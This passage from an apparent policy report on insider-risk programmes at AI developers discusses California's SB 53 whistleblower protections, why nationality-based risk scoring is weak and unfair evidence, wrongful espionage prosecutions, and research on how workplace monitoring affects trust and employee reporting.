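California, where several leading developers are based, has fewer limits. However, privacy regulations that took effect there in January 2026 require many large companies to assess the risks before using software to infer employees' reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. Using a personal baseline for each employee closely fits that description.

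The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for a disclosure they reasonably believe reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

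Outside evaluators aren't on that list. A safety researcher is protected when reporting a danger to the attorney general but, on the wording of these provisions, may not be when reporting it to METR, unless METR also counts as a listed recipient. Engineers with other duties and contractors also seem to fall outside the definition, though California's older whistleblower law protects employees more widely when they report breaches of the law to the authorities. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A developer could close these gaps with a policy that protects anyone who works there when they report concerns in good faith to its approved evaluators.

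### Nationality and personal circumstances

Some security staff want to add nationality, family abroad, debt or divorce to the risk score. Governments do use nationality to recruit people, but a score based on it can miss some of those they recruit. Around 2015, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, one of them a Saudi citizen, to look up its critics' accounts. A US jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. He was an American citizen, so a score based on Saudi nationality would have missed him.

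Citizenship is also weak evidence of theft. Suppose 100 of the hypothetical developer's 400 operators are citizens of a country that recruits technology workers, one operator in 400 steals in a given year, and these 100 are three times as likely to steal as their colleagues. Each of them then has a 0.5% chance of being a thief, and half of all thieves are outside the group. Citizenship has a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 3,000 for copying weights to a personal drive in the earlier example.

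Checking one group of staff more closely than another can make it look riskier than it is. Suppose 5% of staff in a group of 100 and a group of 300 commit some innocent irregularity, and reviewers check 60% of the smaller group but only 20% of the larger one. They would find three irregularities in each group, so the smaller group would look three times as risky even though its members behaved no differently.

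US economic espionage cases show the harm of wrongful accusations. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case four months later, after other scientists explained that his diagrams showed something else. Andrew Chongseh Kim's 2018 study of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act found that about one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of a serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. This is a good reason to have an independent engineer read technical evidence before anyone makes an accusation, though it doesn't prove bias in each case.

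US law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, but export rules can still require a company to keep controlled technology from citizens of certain countries. A developer should take legal advice and apply such a rule openly when it grants access, and should not use the rule as a reason to suspect staff who have been granted access. In the Alfozan case, officials talked about national security early on, but that talk faded within weeks.

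Debt, illness and divorce may be more relevant, since money troubles and grievances appear in many insider cases. But they are also common among honest people, and collecting information about them intrudes on private life. A manager who knows that someone is struggling can offer help or lighter duties without telling the insider-risk team. If a case is already open and the records suggest that someone sold secrets, a lawyer can approve questions about money.

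Signals that seem neutral can also be unfair. An engineer who fasts during Ramadan may work much later for a month, and a parent may log in after the children are asleep. A personal baseline would flag both. Personnel staff may already hold the relevant data, and they can compare how often each group's alerts turn out to be innocent without telling reviewers anyone's background. If one group's alerts are innocent far more often, the rule behind them needs changing.

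### Monitoring, trust and reporting

Research on workplace monitoring mostly concerns productivity, so it applies only loosely to access logs. A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but did find a small increase in stress. Workers' attitudes were better where employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive.

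Monitoring may even encourage some misconduct. In an American survey by Chase Thiel and colleagues, monitored employees reported more rule-breaking, including theft from their employer. Employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment, in which people who knew they were being monitored cheated more often when they had the chance. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when monitored, and the effect was weaker among those who thought they were treated fairly. Stealing weights is much more serious than cheating in an experiment, so these findings are a reason to explain the monitoring and limit it to sensitive systems, not to abandon it.

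An insider-risk programme also depends on staff volunteering information. Tips exposed some of the public cases, and Google might have learned sooner that Ding was away if the intern who swiped his badge had felt able to mention it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. By Wang's account, she reported her own mistake within minutes and still lost her job, and colleagues who believe her have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. A developer can reduce that fear by promising in writing not to discipline staff for accidental access that they report promptly, and by telling staff each year how many such reports it received and what happened to the people who made them.
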